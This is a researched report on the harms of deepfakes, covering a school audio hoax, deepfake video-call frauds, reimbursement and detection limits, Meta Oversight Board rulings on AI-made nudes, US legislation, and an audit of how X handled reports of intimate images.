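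The fake also hurt someone whose voice was not in it. The speaker addresses a "Kathy", and people took this to be Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. In a lawsuit that The Baltimore Banner reported in June 2026, Albert says strangers threatened her and parents accused her of racism. She moved to a less public job, started therapy and installed security cameras. She says the top search results for her name still refer to the clip, and she is asking for a public apology as well as damages. These are allegations, but her request shows that she still wants a public statement on her own behalf two years after the police called the recording a fake.

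### Paying out on a fake video call

The Hong Kong worker was employed by Arup, a British engineering and design firm. In mid-January 2024 he received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. He was suspicious, but Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside after joining a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and other staff. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

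According to the police explanation in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the criminals generated the video of the officer's speech before the call. The figure on screen spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, which would have left little chance for questions. The criminals also used email, WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable.

The worker learned the truth when he checked with the company. By the time police received a report on 29 January, all the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). A call to the real financial officer before the first transfer would have saved all of it, but learning the truth afterwards could not stop transfers he had already made. Arup recorded a cost of £25 million in its 2024 accounts. According to Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*, the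 next year's accounts describe the matter as resolved, but that does not show whether the firm got any money back.

A Singapore case from March 2025 is better documented, because the police published the dates. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a finance director who signed a non-disclosure agreement and then joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of his chief executive. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to a local company account that the criminals controlled, and nearly all of it went on to Hong Kong. On 27 March the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million. He realised what was happening and alerted his bank, which alerted the police. By the next day the Hong Kong police had blocked the money there, and the Singapore police had seized the small remainder.

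The director's discovery therefore stopped the second payment. For the first, it only let the police start chasing the money, which they reached in time because they were just one day behind. Fintech News Singapore reports two more frauds, from April 2026, that suggest how much the delay matters, although it does not describe either as a deepfake.

| Fraud | Amount sent | When the victim found out | Result |
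|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, January 2024 | HK$200 million | After 15 transfers over about a week | £25 million cost in the accounts |
| Fake chief executive on Zoom, Singapore, March 2025 | US$499,000 | The next day | All blocked or seized |
| Altered supplier email, Singapore, April 2026 | US$6.6 million | The next day | All recovered |
| Impersonated chairman on WhatsApp, Singapore, April 2026 | US$36.3 million over five days | After asking the real chairman | About US$20.8 million seized or frozen |

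In the last of these, police secured 57% of the money, and the rest had already been transferred elsewhere. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and police forces like to publicise recoveries. The pattern is still what one would expect, because criminals move money through accounts opened for the purpose, and each transfer makes it harder to find.

Victims in the four accounts discovered the fraud by asking somebody or because the criminals grew greedy, and none of the accounts credits detection software. The Singapore police accordingly advise companies to confirm urgent payment instructions through a channel they already use. This check doesn't require anyone to judge whether a face on a screen is synthetic, and it works equally well against an altered email address. These criminals presumably asked for secrecy to prevent such a check. In a 2026 case, a businessman lost at least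 S$4.9 million after attending a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of Singapore's prime minister, according to the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. Police say that victims of this kind of fraud often have to sign forged non-disclosure agreements first.

### Reimbursement

If the money cannot be found, the loss can only be moved to someone else. The UK has gone further than most countries in this. Since 7 October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to repay customers whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, which British banks call authorised push payment fraud. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days. It then recovers half from the bank that received the money, which gives the receiving bank a reason to check more carefully who opens accounts with it.

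It matters that someone deceived the victim into paying, not whether they used a deepfake, a forged letter or only persuasion. She does not have to prove that a voice or video was synthetic, so authenticity detection has almost no part in the process.

The regulator capped reimbursement at £85,000 per claim, and a bank may deduct up to £100. The rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, and only transfers between UK accounts. A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it cannot refuse a vulnerable customer for negligence. The rule would not have covered Arup, a large company that paid from Hong Kong, and Arup's loss was nearly 300 times the cap.

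The regulator reported that in the scheme's first three months, to the end of 2024, victims got back 86% of the money lost in the cases it covers. That percentage leaves out everyone whose payment fell outside the rule, for example because it went abroad. It also measures only money, and a retired person who gets £20,000 back may well still feel ashamed or be afraid to answer the phone.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

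Sometimes a person with a genuine recording needs help. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno study the "liar's dividend", the support that a politician keeps by falsely calling a scandal fake. A similar problem arises in court. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 Tesla crash, the family of the driver, Walter Huang, wanted to use a recorded 2016 interview in which Elon Musk praised the cars' ability to drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers said they could not vouch for it because Musk was a likely target for deepfakes. In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling and moved to have Musk answer questions under oath about what he had said. Without a step like this, any well-known person could disown any recording.

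Forensic analysis can help, but it doesn't always settle the matter. Also in 2023, Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two leaked audio clips of him criticising his own party were fabricated. Specialists who examined both clips for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but reached no firm conclusion about the first.

The evidence that false denials work is mixed. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022, Schiff and colleagues found that falsely calling a scandal fake won back support when people had read about it, but did little when they had watched a video of it. Convincing synthetic video was rarer then, so viewers today may be more willing to believe such denials.

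For the person with the genuine recording, proof of authenticity is most of the remedy, because the harm is not being believed. Authenticity is hard to prove, though, because a detector can find no sign of AI even when AI was used. Better evidence comes from outside the file, such as the original recording on the phone that made it, a signed record of its origin, or another person who was in the room.

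In the Pikesville case, Eiswert told the truth when he said that the clip was fake, but he sounded like someone falsely dismissing a real recording. Malone worried that the hoax would undermine people with real experiences of racism, and the next student who records a teacher's slur may well be told that the recording is probably AI.

### How detectors do outside the laboratory

Detectors do worse on the material that reaches victims than on the tests their makers publish. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of images, audio and video that people had come across on social media and other sites in 2024 and suspected of being fake. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.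 Compared with earlier benchmarks, the average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An almost perfect detector that lost half its score would be close to guessing.

Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on some of the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Detectors and generators have changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. Detectors are still weaker on unfamiliar material, and a victim usually has a compressed copy of a fake made with an unknown tool.

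The Pikesville clip was a typical example, an edited audio file with noise added. Specialists still identified it as fake by running several programs and listening for breaths, pauses and an oddly clean background. A principal with one free detector and an angry crowd outside would have been in a much weaker position. A score of "72% likely AI" would not have quieted the crowd, and a score of "likely real", which such tools also give to fakes, could have ended Eiswert's career.

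### When detection reduces the harm

Whether detection can help depends on more than its accuracy. It could help Eiswert and Arup because the harm came from people believing the fakes. The school system acted on what it thought Eiswert had said, and the Arup finance worker paid because he thought he was obeying his superior.

A forensic finding also has to come before the decision it is meant to inform. A warning one minute before a bank transfer can save the whole sum, but a week later it may save nothing. An employer makes a series of decisions, and most of them can be reversed. The school system removed Eiswert at once, before any expert could have examined the clip, and putting him on paid leave during an inquiry was defensible. Each day after that, it decided again to keep him out of his school and say nothing in his favour. A forensic finding two days in was too late for the first decision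 but in time for the later ones.

The finding also has to reach the people who decide, and it has to come from someone they trust. The two cases differ most on this point. One employee controlled Arup's payments, so one phone call would have been enough. Eiswert's job depended on a handful of officials, who had the union's analysis but did not act on it until the police, who had no stake in the dispute, said much the same thing. His reputation depended on a great many strangers, most of whom made up their minds on the first day and never heard from an expert. A finding can get someone their job back if the employer accepts it, but no one can deliver it to everyone who heard the clip.

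## Nude images marked as AI-made: why Meta's Oversight Board rejected labels

Eric Eiswert lost his position because people believed a fake recording of him. The followers of one Instagram account were not misled in this way. The account described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women, and when it posted a nude picture of an Indian public figure, it added hashtags marking it as AI-made. The picture stayed up until the case reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts but not its policy recommendations.

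### Two AI nudes of public figures

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (July 2024) ruled on the Indian picture together with one from the United States. The Indian picture showed the woman naked from behind, with her face visible. The same post included a similar picture of her in beachwear, probably the source of the fake. The American picture showed someone groping a naked woman's breast, and the caption named the public figure she resembled. The user who posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations told the Board that the aim was to entertain people, not to degrade anyone.

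Meta's software removed the American picture automatically because company specialists had already ruled against an identical copy. A user reported the Indian picture as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The system closed the user's appeal too. Meta told the Board that this can happen to any report, except one about child sexual abuse material, if no reviewer reaches it in time and the software does not rate a violation as highly likely. Meta called leaving the picture up a mistake and removed it only after the Board picked the case. It later disabled the account that had posted the picture.

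The user who posted the American picture also appealed, and the system automatically closed that appeal too, so the practice denied review both to people who report images and to people who post them. The Board worried that users may not know that nobody has read their report, and that even a 48-hour wait does harm with images of this kind. It made no recommendation about automatic closing because it did not know enough about how Meta uses the practice elsewhere.

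### The argument against a label

In an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board had recommended labels as a way to stop manipulated posts from misleading people. In the case of the nudes, it applied international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must be the least intrusive one that achieves its purpose. A label intrudes less than removal because the picture stays available, and it might be enough if the harm lay in viewers' false beliefs. But the Board held that the harm "stems from the sharing and viewing of the image itself", and not solely from people being misled, and concluded that only removal would protect the women.

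Knowing that the Indian picture was synthetic was still useful, because it gave Meta a reason to remove it. Meta bans what it calls "derogatory sexualized photoshop", such as a real person's head on a nude body, and presumes that the person does not want such an image. The post's hashtags were part of the evidence against it, though the poster might have offered them as an excuse. The picture did not break Meta's general nudity rule, which bans close-ups of naked buttocks, because it was not a close-up. The Board pointed out that a similar picture without obvious signs of AI would have stayed on Instagram.

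The Board wanted Meta to apply the same reasoning more widely. Meta's policy on non-consensual intimate images requires some sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a press report of a leak or a complaint from the person. The Board recommended that Meta also treat AI generation or manipulation as a sign. It also asked Meta to change "derogatory" to "non-consensual" and to move the photoshop rule out of its bullying policy, where few people would look for it. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get sexual fakes removed, told the Board it had never heard of the rule.

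### A private woman who had closed her account

The Board's next case of this kind involved a woman who was not a public figure. In September 2025 a user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, of her adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, issued in June 2026, Meta's software flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but no reviewer looked at it. Two users reported it as pornography a few days later, and one of them appealed, but no reviewer looked at the reports or the appeal. The user who appealed then told the Board that the video impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had closed her Instagram account, but the poster was still making sexualised content with her image.

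When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists examined the video and left it up for adults only. They considered three rules.

| Meta's rule | Does it require a sign of non-consent? | Meta's view of the Indian nude | Meta's view of the 2026 video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory sexualised photoshop | No | Broke the rule | Allowed, as she was neither near nude by this rule's definition nor in a suggestive pose |
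| Adult nudity | No | Allowed, as it was not a close-up | Allowed for adults only |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Yes | Not assessed | Allowed, as she had not reported it |

Neither rule applied to the eight-second video. The photoshop rule does not require a sign of non-consent, but it covers only the more explicit images. The policy on non-consensual intimate images has a wider definition of near nudity, which includes lingerie, but it does require such a sign. Meta told the Board that a report from the woman herself would have made the video a violation, but that without one it had no indication that she was "a real person".

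The Board overruled Meta. It held that AI-made impersonation is non-consensual by default and that Meta should list it as a sign of non-consent. It rejected a label for the same reason as in 2024. It also rejected the adults-only setting, because it does little to stop a video from spreading and because the people whose opinions could most damage a woman's life are mostly adults.

To decide such a case, a moderator has to know both that the video is AI-made and that it shows a real woman. AI tools also make sexual videos of people who do not exist, and the Board accepted that Meta might reasonably treat a video as one of these if the poster disclosed the use of AI and nothing pointed to a real person. A detector or an origin record can help show that a video is AI-made, which is why the Board again asked Meta to make signed origin records work across its platforms. In this case, it took a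 friend to recognise the woman. The Board considered software that would search for a user's face, but rejected it because of the risks of surveillance and bias.

It is unclear how much Meta's reviewers could have known from the original reports. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, a public comment on the case, says users explicitly reported the video as non-consensual impersonation. According to the Board, they reported it for pornography, and the explanation about the friend came with the appeal to the Board. Meta's forms may explain the difference. Its special form for intimate images had an option for deepfakes, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it, and the Board lists this case under Colombia, Mexico and Peru. The Board asked Meta to add a separate category for AI impersonation to its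 ordinary forms worldwide.

### Meta's answer about false reports

Meta's main argument against acting on a friend's word is that it cannot verify, at its scale, whether the friend speaks for the woman. Somebody could make a false claim to take down images that consenting adults had shared. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), a reply updated on 22 September 2026, gives this reason for the company's caution about "connected accounts", a feature the Board had proposed that would let users name trusted people to report on their behalf. Meta also said that treating AI impersonation as a sign of non-consent was not "operationally feasible" in its policy on non-consensual intimate images. People sometimes share near-nude AI images of themselves in an affirming way, Meta argued, and removal would be too harsh. It agreed to comply with the ruling on the video and marked all three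 new recommendations "assessing feasibility".

The worry about false reports is fair. A jealous former partner, or anyone who disapproves of a woman's own pictures, could report them. The Board admitted in 2024 that presuming AI-made sexual images to be non-consensual would sometimes remove consensual ones. But Meta's example fits the 2024 proposal, which covered any AI-made sexual image, better than the 2026 one. A woman who posts an AI picture of herself is not impersonating anybody. Wrongly leaving up a fake is also harder to correct than wrongly removing a picture, because Meta can restore the picture but nobody can undo the fake's views. This assumes that someone reads the appeals, which did not happen in either of the Board's cases.

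Connected accounts would have helped the woman in the video only if she had named someone before she closed her account, and few people would think to do that in case of a sexual deepfake. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider reports from any user who recognises a person without an account. That would have covered her, but it is also the option most open to false claims.

Meta has been slow even where it agreed with the Board. It promised in its *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (September 2024) to replace the word "photoshop" with a broader term, but in June 2026 the Board found that it was still working on the wording. Meta had a better reason for keeping "derogatory". The existing rule requires no evidence about consent, and Meta feared that adding "non-consensual" would introduce such a requirement and narrow the rule. In October 2025 Meta extended its policy on non-consensual intimate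 images to AI-generated ones, but it still wants a separate sign that the person did not consent.

### Evidence for the Board's premise

Both rulings depend on the claim that a sexual fake does harm whether or not anyone believes it. The Board cited research on the suffering of people whose intimate images others had shared, but no study that compared labelled fakes with unlabelled ones. The closest thing to a test is Kugler and Pace's survey of American adults, which found that a label did not make a pornographic deepfake seem less wrong.

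That survey was the main one of three studies. Respondents considered pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted their makers criminally punished. They judged other deepfakes less wrong if the video was labeled or if it did not show something inherently discrediting, such as illegal drug use. They thus seem to have treated a label as a remedy for a false accusation, but not for the sexual use of someone's face. A follow-up study found support for civil as well as criminal liability. In another, people judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a real intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

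Because these are onlookers' judgments, they support the Board more on whether such images are wrong than on how they hurt victims. Victims know more about the hurt, but general surveys include few of them. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography. That is about 350 people, or an average of 35 per country, which makes it hard to compare types of fake in detail.

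Interviews show the harm more clearly. A woman quoted in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) had used an AI app with her boyfriend to make kissing and hugging videos for fun. They broke up, she married, and he sent the videos to her husband. She was humiliated and feared a divorce. She had agreed to make the videos, and they apparently contained no nudity. Labeling them as AI-made would probably have done little for her, because the relationship was real and her husband now had the videos. Participants stressed that such content is hard to undo and can resurface when a person is most vulnerable.

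McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), who argue for making it a crime to create such images, describe women who experienced the creation of the image as an assault. They report that the image felt real to these women even though they knew AI had made it. They also describe constant vigilance and a deep loss of trust. A label does not help with these reactions, because the women already know that the images are AI-made.

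The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, lists findings on the same subject. Victims may be afraid to go out because the people they meet might have seen the forgeries, and the senators call the resulting distrust, stigma and isolation "social rupture". They also describe a "silencing effect", in which victims withdraw from online spaces and public discussion to avoid more abuse. Legislators write findings to justify a bill, so this list is weaker evidence than the interviews, but it fits the case of the woman in the Instagram video. She closed her account, which did not stop the poster but took away her simplest way of reporting them.

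Direct comparisons of real and synthetic images by people who have experienced both are rare. Paris Hilton has experienced both. A former boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, and she says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are now online. When she campaigned for the DEFIANCE Act in November 2026, she spoke of "what it feels like to have your body exposed without your consent" (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Those words could describe either the leaked video or the deepfakes. She is a celebrity arguing for a law, and other victims may feel differently. The Board reported that researchers think the harm of sexual deepfakes may be as severe as that of real images.

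Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from Breakthrough Trust, an Indian organisation, which told the Board that police and courts often ask women why they put pictures of themselves online, even when the images are deepfakes. A label would not help with an official who already knows the picture is fake and still blames the woman.

Other evidence suggests that some of the harm comes from people believing the image is real. The Board mentioned an 18-year-old woman in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. If they believed the photograph, a quick and trusted statement that it was fake might have mattered more than anything else, though it might have changed nothing if they killed her because other people were talking. Experts told the Board in 2026 that in some conservative communities even a fully clothed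 AI image of a woman with men can lead to ostracism, forced marriage or violence. Such cases are a reason to publish a correction as well as remove the image. The Board showed that a label is not enough for a sexual fake, but it did not show that a label is useless.

### Whether a known fiction can wrong someone

A sceptic might say that a nude that everybody knows to be invented is closer to a drawing or a daydream than to a leaked photograph. In *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Kirkpatrick examines the view behind this objection, that a deepfake is wrong only if it harms someone. On that view, a clearly marked fake that teaches people about manipulated video may be harmless to the person in it, and if somebody later cuts out the warning and spreads the clip, whoever spread it is at fault.

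Kirkpatrick tests this view with a case from another philosopher, Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures a woman has put online. The technology guarantees that he can never share it and that neither she nor anyone else will ever learn of it. Her reputation, job and peace of mind are safe, so it is hard to show under a theory based on harm that he did anything wrong. Öhman expects most people to say he has still done something wrong.

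Kirkpatrick compares the man to a trespasser who crosses your land without damaging it. The trespasser still wrongs you, because you have the right to decide who enters. Kirkpatrick thinks people have similar authority over their face and likeness, and that the man used the woman's to depict acts she never performed. On this view, deepfakes also differ from fantasies, because a daydream stays in the dreamer's head, whereas a deepfake uses data that identify a person to make a new object. Artistic depiction is still permissible. Öhman argues that pornographic deepfakes are wrong because they belong to a system that oppresses women. Kirkpatrick agrees that this explains much of their seriousness, but thinks one would also wrong a rich and powerful man.

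Kirkpatrick admits that some readers will feel no wrong in the secret case, and calls this disagreement an "intuition stalemate". The question about labels does not depend on resolving it. Öhman removed every viewer from his example, but a labelled nude on Instagram has viewers, and its subject may well find out. Humiliation, blame and fear of meeting someone who has seen the picture are harms in the ordinary sense, so even someone who cares only about harm can object to it. To defend the picture, the sceptic would need evidence that a label reduces those harms. Victims' accounts suggest that it does not, though they were not asked to compare labelled images with unlabelled ones.

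Other writers reach the Board's conclusion for different reasons. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, considers the central harm to be making and circulating the images without consent, and treats them as a way of exercising power over women. The Integrity Institute counts impersonation without permission as a harm separate from sexual exposure, because impersonation itself violates a person's autonomy.

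### Whether a label is a legal defence

In law, whether a label matters depends on what a victim must prove. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, an American law review article, argues for using defamation, the law against false statements that damage a reputation. It treats the interests at stake as primarily social and reputational, and finds that a pornographic deepfake will often meet defamation's basic requirements. But if the deepfake were clearly labelled, the defendant could reply that viewers knew the scene was invented and so were told nothing false about the woman. Rothman, in *Reframing Deepfakes*, separates two tests for regulating deepfakes, whether the person authorised the use and whether it deceives. A labelled deepfake can pass the second test and still be unauthorised.

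The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which set the 48-hour removal deadline, also makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. A computer-made image counts as a "digital forgery" under the Act if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic one. The Act does not mention labels, and its wording leaves their effect open to argument. A defendant who printed "AI-generated" across a picture could argue that a reasonable person viewing the whole picture, including the words, would know it was fake. A prosecutor could reply that the test is how lifelike the body and face are, and that a caption beside the picture is not part of it.

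The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, would close this gap. It uses the same test of whether an image is indistinguishable from an authentic one, but specifies that a label, accompanying information or the setting makes no difference. The U.S. Senate wrote in its findings that labels do not mitigate the harm. A crude fake would fall outside the bill with or without a label, because it is not lifelike enough to pass the test. Meta's rules are broader. Since 2024 the company has said that it removes AI-made nudity whether or not it looks photorealistic, with a few exceptions.

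A victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared the forgery, made or kept it in order to share it, or requested and received it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented. She could also sue over the making alone, but only if it harmed her or was reasonably likely to. The bill would probably not cover Öhman's undiscoverable image, so on this point the senators followed the view that Kirkpatrick rejects. The bill sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and the victim could claim her actual losses instead. A court could let her sue under a pseudonym and order the defendant to delete the image. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the violation, or from turning 18 if that came later.

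The Oversight Board notes that Peru and Colombia have made the use of a deepfake an aggravating factor in a crime.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. The House still has the bill at its desk and has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. For now, an American whose abuser labeled the picture as AI-made has to rely on state laws, older civil claims such as defamation, and the Take It Down Act, whose wording is unsettled.

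## Fifty test images on X: how a report succeeds or fails

When users reported the Indian nude and the eight-second video to Instagram, no reviewer read their reports. This became known because the Oversight Board took up the two posts. Outsiders can seldom see what happens to a report, so in 2024 a group led by Li Qiwei, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, posted nude images on X, formerly Twitter, and then reported them. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this audit, a test that feeds a system controlled inputs and records the results. The group reported 25 images as copyright infringement, and X removed all of them within about 25 hours. They reported 25 copies of the same images as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks.

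### How the test worked

The researchers used an AI model to make five pictures, each showing a different invented woman from the waist up with her face visible. All five women looked white and about 25 to 35 years old, so that bias by race, age or gender would not affect the comparison. Ten new X accounts each posted all five pictures over two days, with the hashtags #porn, #hot and #xxx. The accounts had no profile photos and followed popular pages about cooking, sport, photography and pets. The researchers then waited at least ten days to see whether X would act without a report, and it did not.

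Each invented woman also had an X account for filing complaints. For the pictures on five of the posting accounts, she filled in X's form for non-consensual nudity and wrote, "This is a photo of me. I do not consent to it being posted." A week later she reported the other five accounts on the copyright form, claiming to own the photo. Every picture therefore went through each channel five times, with the same complainant. Both messages called the picture a photo, so X did not have to decide whether it was synthetic.

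| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | Required | Required |
| Street address | Required | Not required |
| Official identification | Not required | Required |
| Link to the original image | Required | Not required |
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Result for the posting accounts | Five temporary suspensions | None |

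X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, since all the reported copies of one woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other. The fastest removal took about 13 hours. X's written policy was to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of non-consensual nudity, a harsher penalty than the copyright offenders received, but the accounts in the nudity group were neither suspended nor warned.

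X also took down 25 copies while leaving 25 identical ones online. Trial runs had already shown that reporting one copy did not remove another, even when the same account had posted both, so a victim had to find and list every copy.

### What the result can and cannot show

The difference is unlikely to be luck. Because of the batches, the 25 copyright reports were probably not 25 separate decisions, so it is safer to count accounts. If X had picked five of the ten accounts at random and removed their pictures, a split this clean would occur about once in 126 tries.

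The cause is less certain, because the two reports differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright message was longer, because X had responded to a brief version in a trial run by asking for more information. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot genuinely provide. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so a reviewer who saw the hashtags might have taken the posts for ordinary pornography. A real victim with identification might have had more success. Still, X never replied to the nudity reports, even to ask for more information as it had with the brief copyright notice. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a reviewer rejected the nudity reports or never opened them.

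The posts averaged eight views in three weeks, and none got a like or a comment. A fake that thousands of people see might draw more reports and a quicker response. The audit also covered one platform, one type of victim and American law, so it gives no removal rate for Instagram or Reddit.

Li and colleagues deliberately kept the number of views low by not promoting the posts. They also ran each face through a facial-recognition service and reverse-image searches to check that it resembled no real person. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. Their 25 copyright notices added little to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year.

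The study still had some ethical problems. The researchers acknowledge that developers often train models for sexual images on pictures of people who never agreed to it, and the copyright notices made claims on behalf of women who did not exist. The university's review board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, which Li and colleagues say suggests that researchers cannot rely on such boards alone. They judged that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and it is hard to think of another way to run a controlled test without using victims' own images.

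### Why X acted on copyright

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, gives websites a strong reason to act on notices. If a user posts somebody else's photograph, the copyright owner may have a claim against the site as well as the user. The law protects the site from that claim if, among other conditions, the site promptly removes the photograph after a valid notice. A site that ignores notices can lose this protection and face liability that Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy blog, calls "potentially ruinous".

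In 2024 a report of an intimate image carried no such threat. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post, but not from copyright claims. Forty-eight states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, but these mainly punished the person who posted them. X's nudity policy was the company's own rule, and X faced no legal penalty for breaking it.

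*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's conclusion: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the forms and messages also differed. In a more recent case, X persuaded a tribunal in British Columbia in November 2026 that a provincial law could not be used to order it to delete an intimate image (Steacy, 2026, *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*). So legal pressure presumably works best when the law plainly binds the platform and the platform has something to lose.

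X deleted pictures and suspended accounts in response to copyright complaints filed under invented names and randomly chosen addresses. A process that removes images so quickly and with so little checking helps victims, but it would also help someone who wanted to remove a critic's photographs. Li told Hindi that a law requiring fast removal could cause "collateral damage" of this kind.

### Who can use a copyright notice

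Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. A woman who took a nude selfie owns the copyright and can send a notice if a former partner posts the picture. If the partner took the picture or filmed her secretly, he is the likely owner. If an abuser made a deepfake from her own selfie, she may have some claim, but if he used a headshot that her employer's photographer took, she does not own even the source image. Many victims of sexual deepfakes therefore could not truthfully write "I own the copyright to this photo", the sentence that worked in the audit.

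A notice can also put the victim in danger. X requires her full name, street address and email address, and passes the complaint on to the person who posted the image. In the audit, each suspended account received the whole notice by email. A woman hiding from a violent former partner who posted the image would be sending him her address. X also asks for a link to the original image, which makes little sense if the original was private. Some victims pay a company to send notices for them, but many cannot afford it.

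Some sites ignore notices. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* describes one site that, as far as the researchers could tell, honours no copyright notices and has no formal way to request removal. Posts on the message board 4chan vanish within days, so a notice probably arrives too late to matter.

Some copyright scholars object for a different reason. They argue that using copyright law to protect sexual privacy distorts a system meant to reward creative work. One victim who had used copyright notices wanted to keep the procedure but change what claimants have to prove, telling interviewers that "proving that you're in the work, and it wasn't consensual" should be enough. The claimant would in effect sign a sworn statement, and the person who posted the image could reply.

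### A baseline from before the law changed

The audit appeared at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, in October 2026, two years after the researchers collected the data. In between, on 19 May 2026, the 48-hour removal deadline in the US Take It Down Act took effect for platforms. The audit's zero out of 25 therefore describes X before that duty existed and is a poor guide to what X does today.

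Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since then. The nearest thing is *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, from Indicator, a publication about online deception. Its staff checked 16 apps and platforms for reporting forms three times between 12 and 19 May. They found a way to report a synthetic intimate image on every one except Apple's App Store. X had added the option "Report content under the US Take It Down Act" inside its app. Indicator did not test whether reports led to removals.

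A repeat of the test on X could add a third group of images, reported through the new option, to compare the new legal duty with copyright and with X's own policy. Outsiders would have to run it because, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out, the Act does not require platforms to publish removal figures.

### What reporting costs the person who reports

The women in the audit were invented, so it could not show how distressing reporting is for real people. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 American adults whose intimate images others had made or shared without consent. The interviews averaged 106 minutes, and a consultant trained in crisis counselling sat in on each. All the interviewees had at least begun a report, so the study leaves out people who gave up before starting. Most of the cases it describes involve real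 photographs, but the forms and the work of finding each copy are largely the same for fakes.

Reporting the images means looking at the abuse again and again. Thieves stole one participant's nude photos in a Snapchat breach, and the photos appeared on sites alongside identifying details. The participant no longer had the files, so they could report the photos only by finding them on those sites and taking screenshots. They deleted the screenshots afterwards, then had to repeat the process five more times when a report failed or the photos reappeared. Some victims searched through dozens of pages of other people's abuse to find their own. Another participant feared accidentally "liking" the picture and alerting the man who was threatening him.

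Harlan and colleagues reached a similar view of the process. Between February and May 2026 they worked through the rules and report forms of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would, noting each screen and category. They add that a victim who searches for her own image faces practical risks as well as emotional ones. The platform's ranking software may treat the search as a sign of interest and show the image to more people. If an abusive partner has put spyware on her phone, he may learn from her searches what she is doing.

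The categories on the forms are another obstacle. Reddit lists "Non-consensual intimate media" on its first menu. Facebook and Instagram put it under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content", and TikTok under "Violence or abuse" and "Sexual content". Most of the seven platforms allow only one choice. An Instagram account used stolen erotic photos to impersonate one interviewee and solicit sex from their followers. The interviewee could report impersonation, harassment or sexual content, but not all three, and went online to find out which was most likely to work. They then reported the account every day and asked friends to report it too. Instagram disabled the account for three days.

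Victims who protect themselves can also lose the ability to report abuse. One woman blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to post her nude photos, and Reddit then prevented her from reporting him. On Discord, a chat service, she deleted his messages because she could not bear to see them, which also removed the evidence she needed to report him. When she reported another man there, moderators banned her for several days for "unsafe activity".

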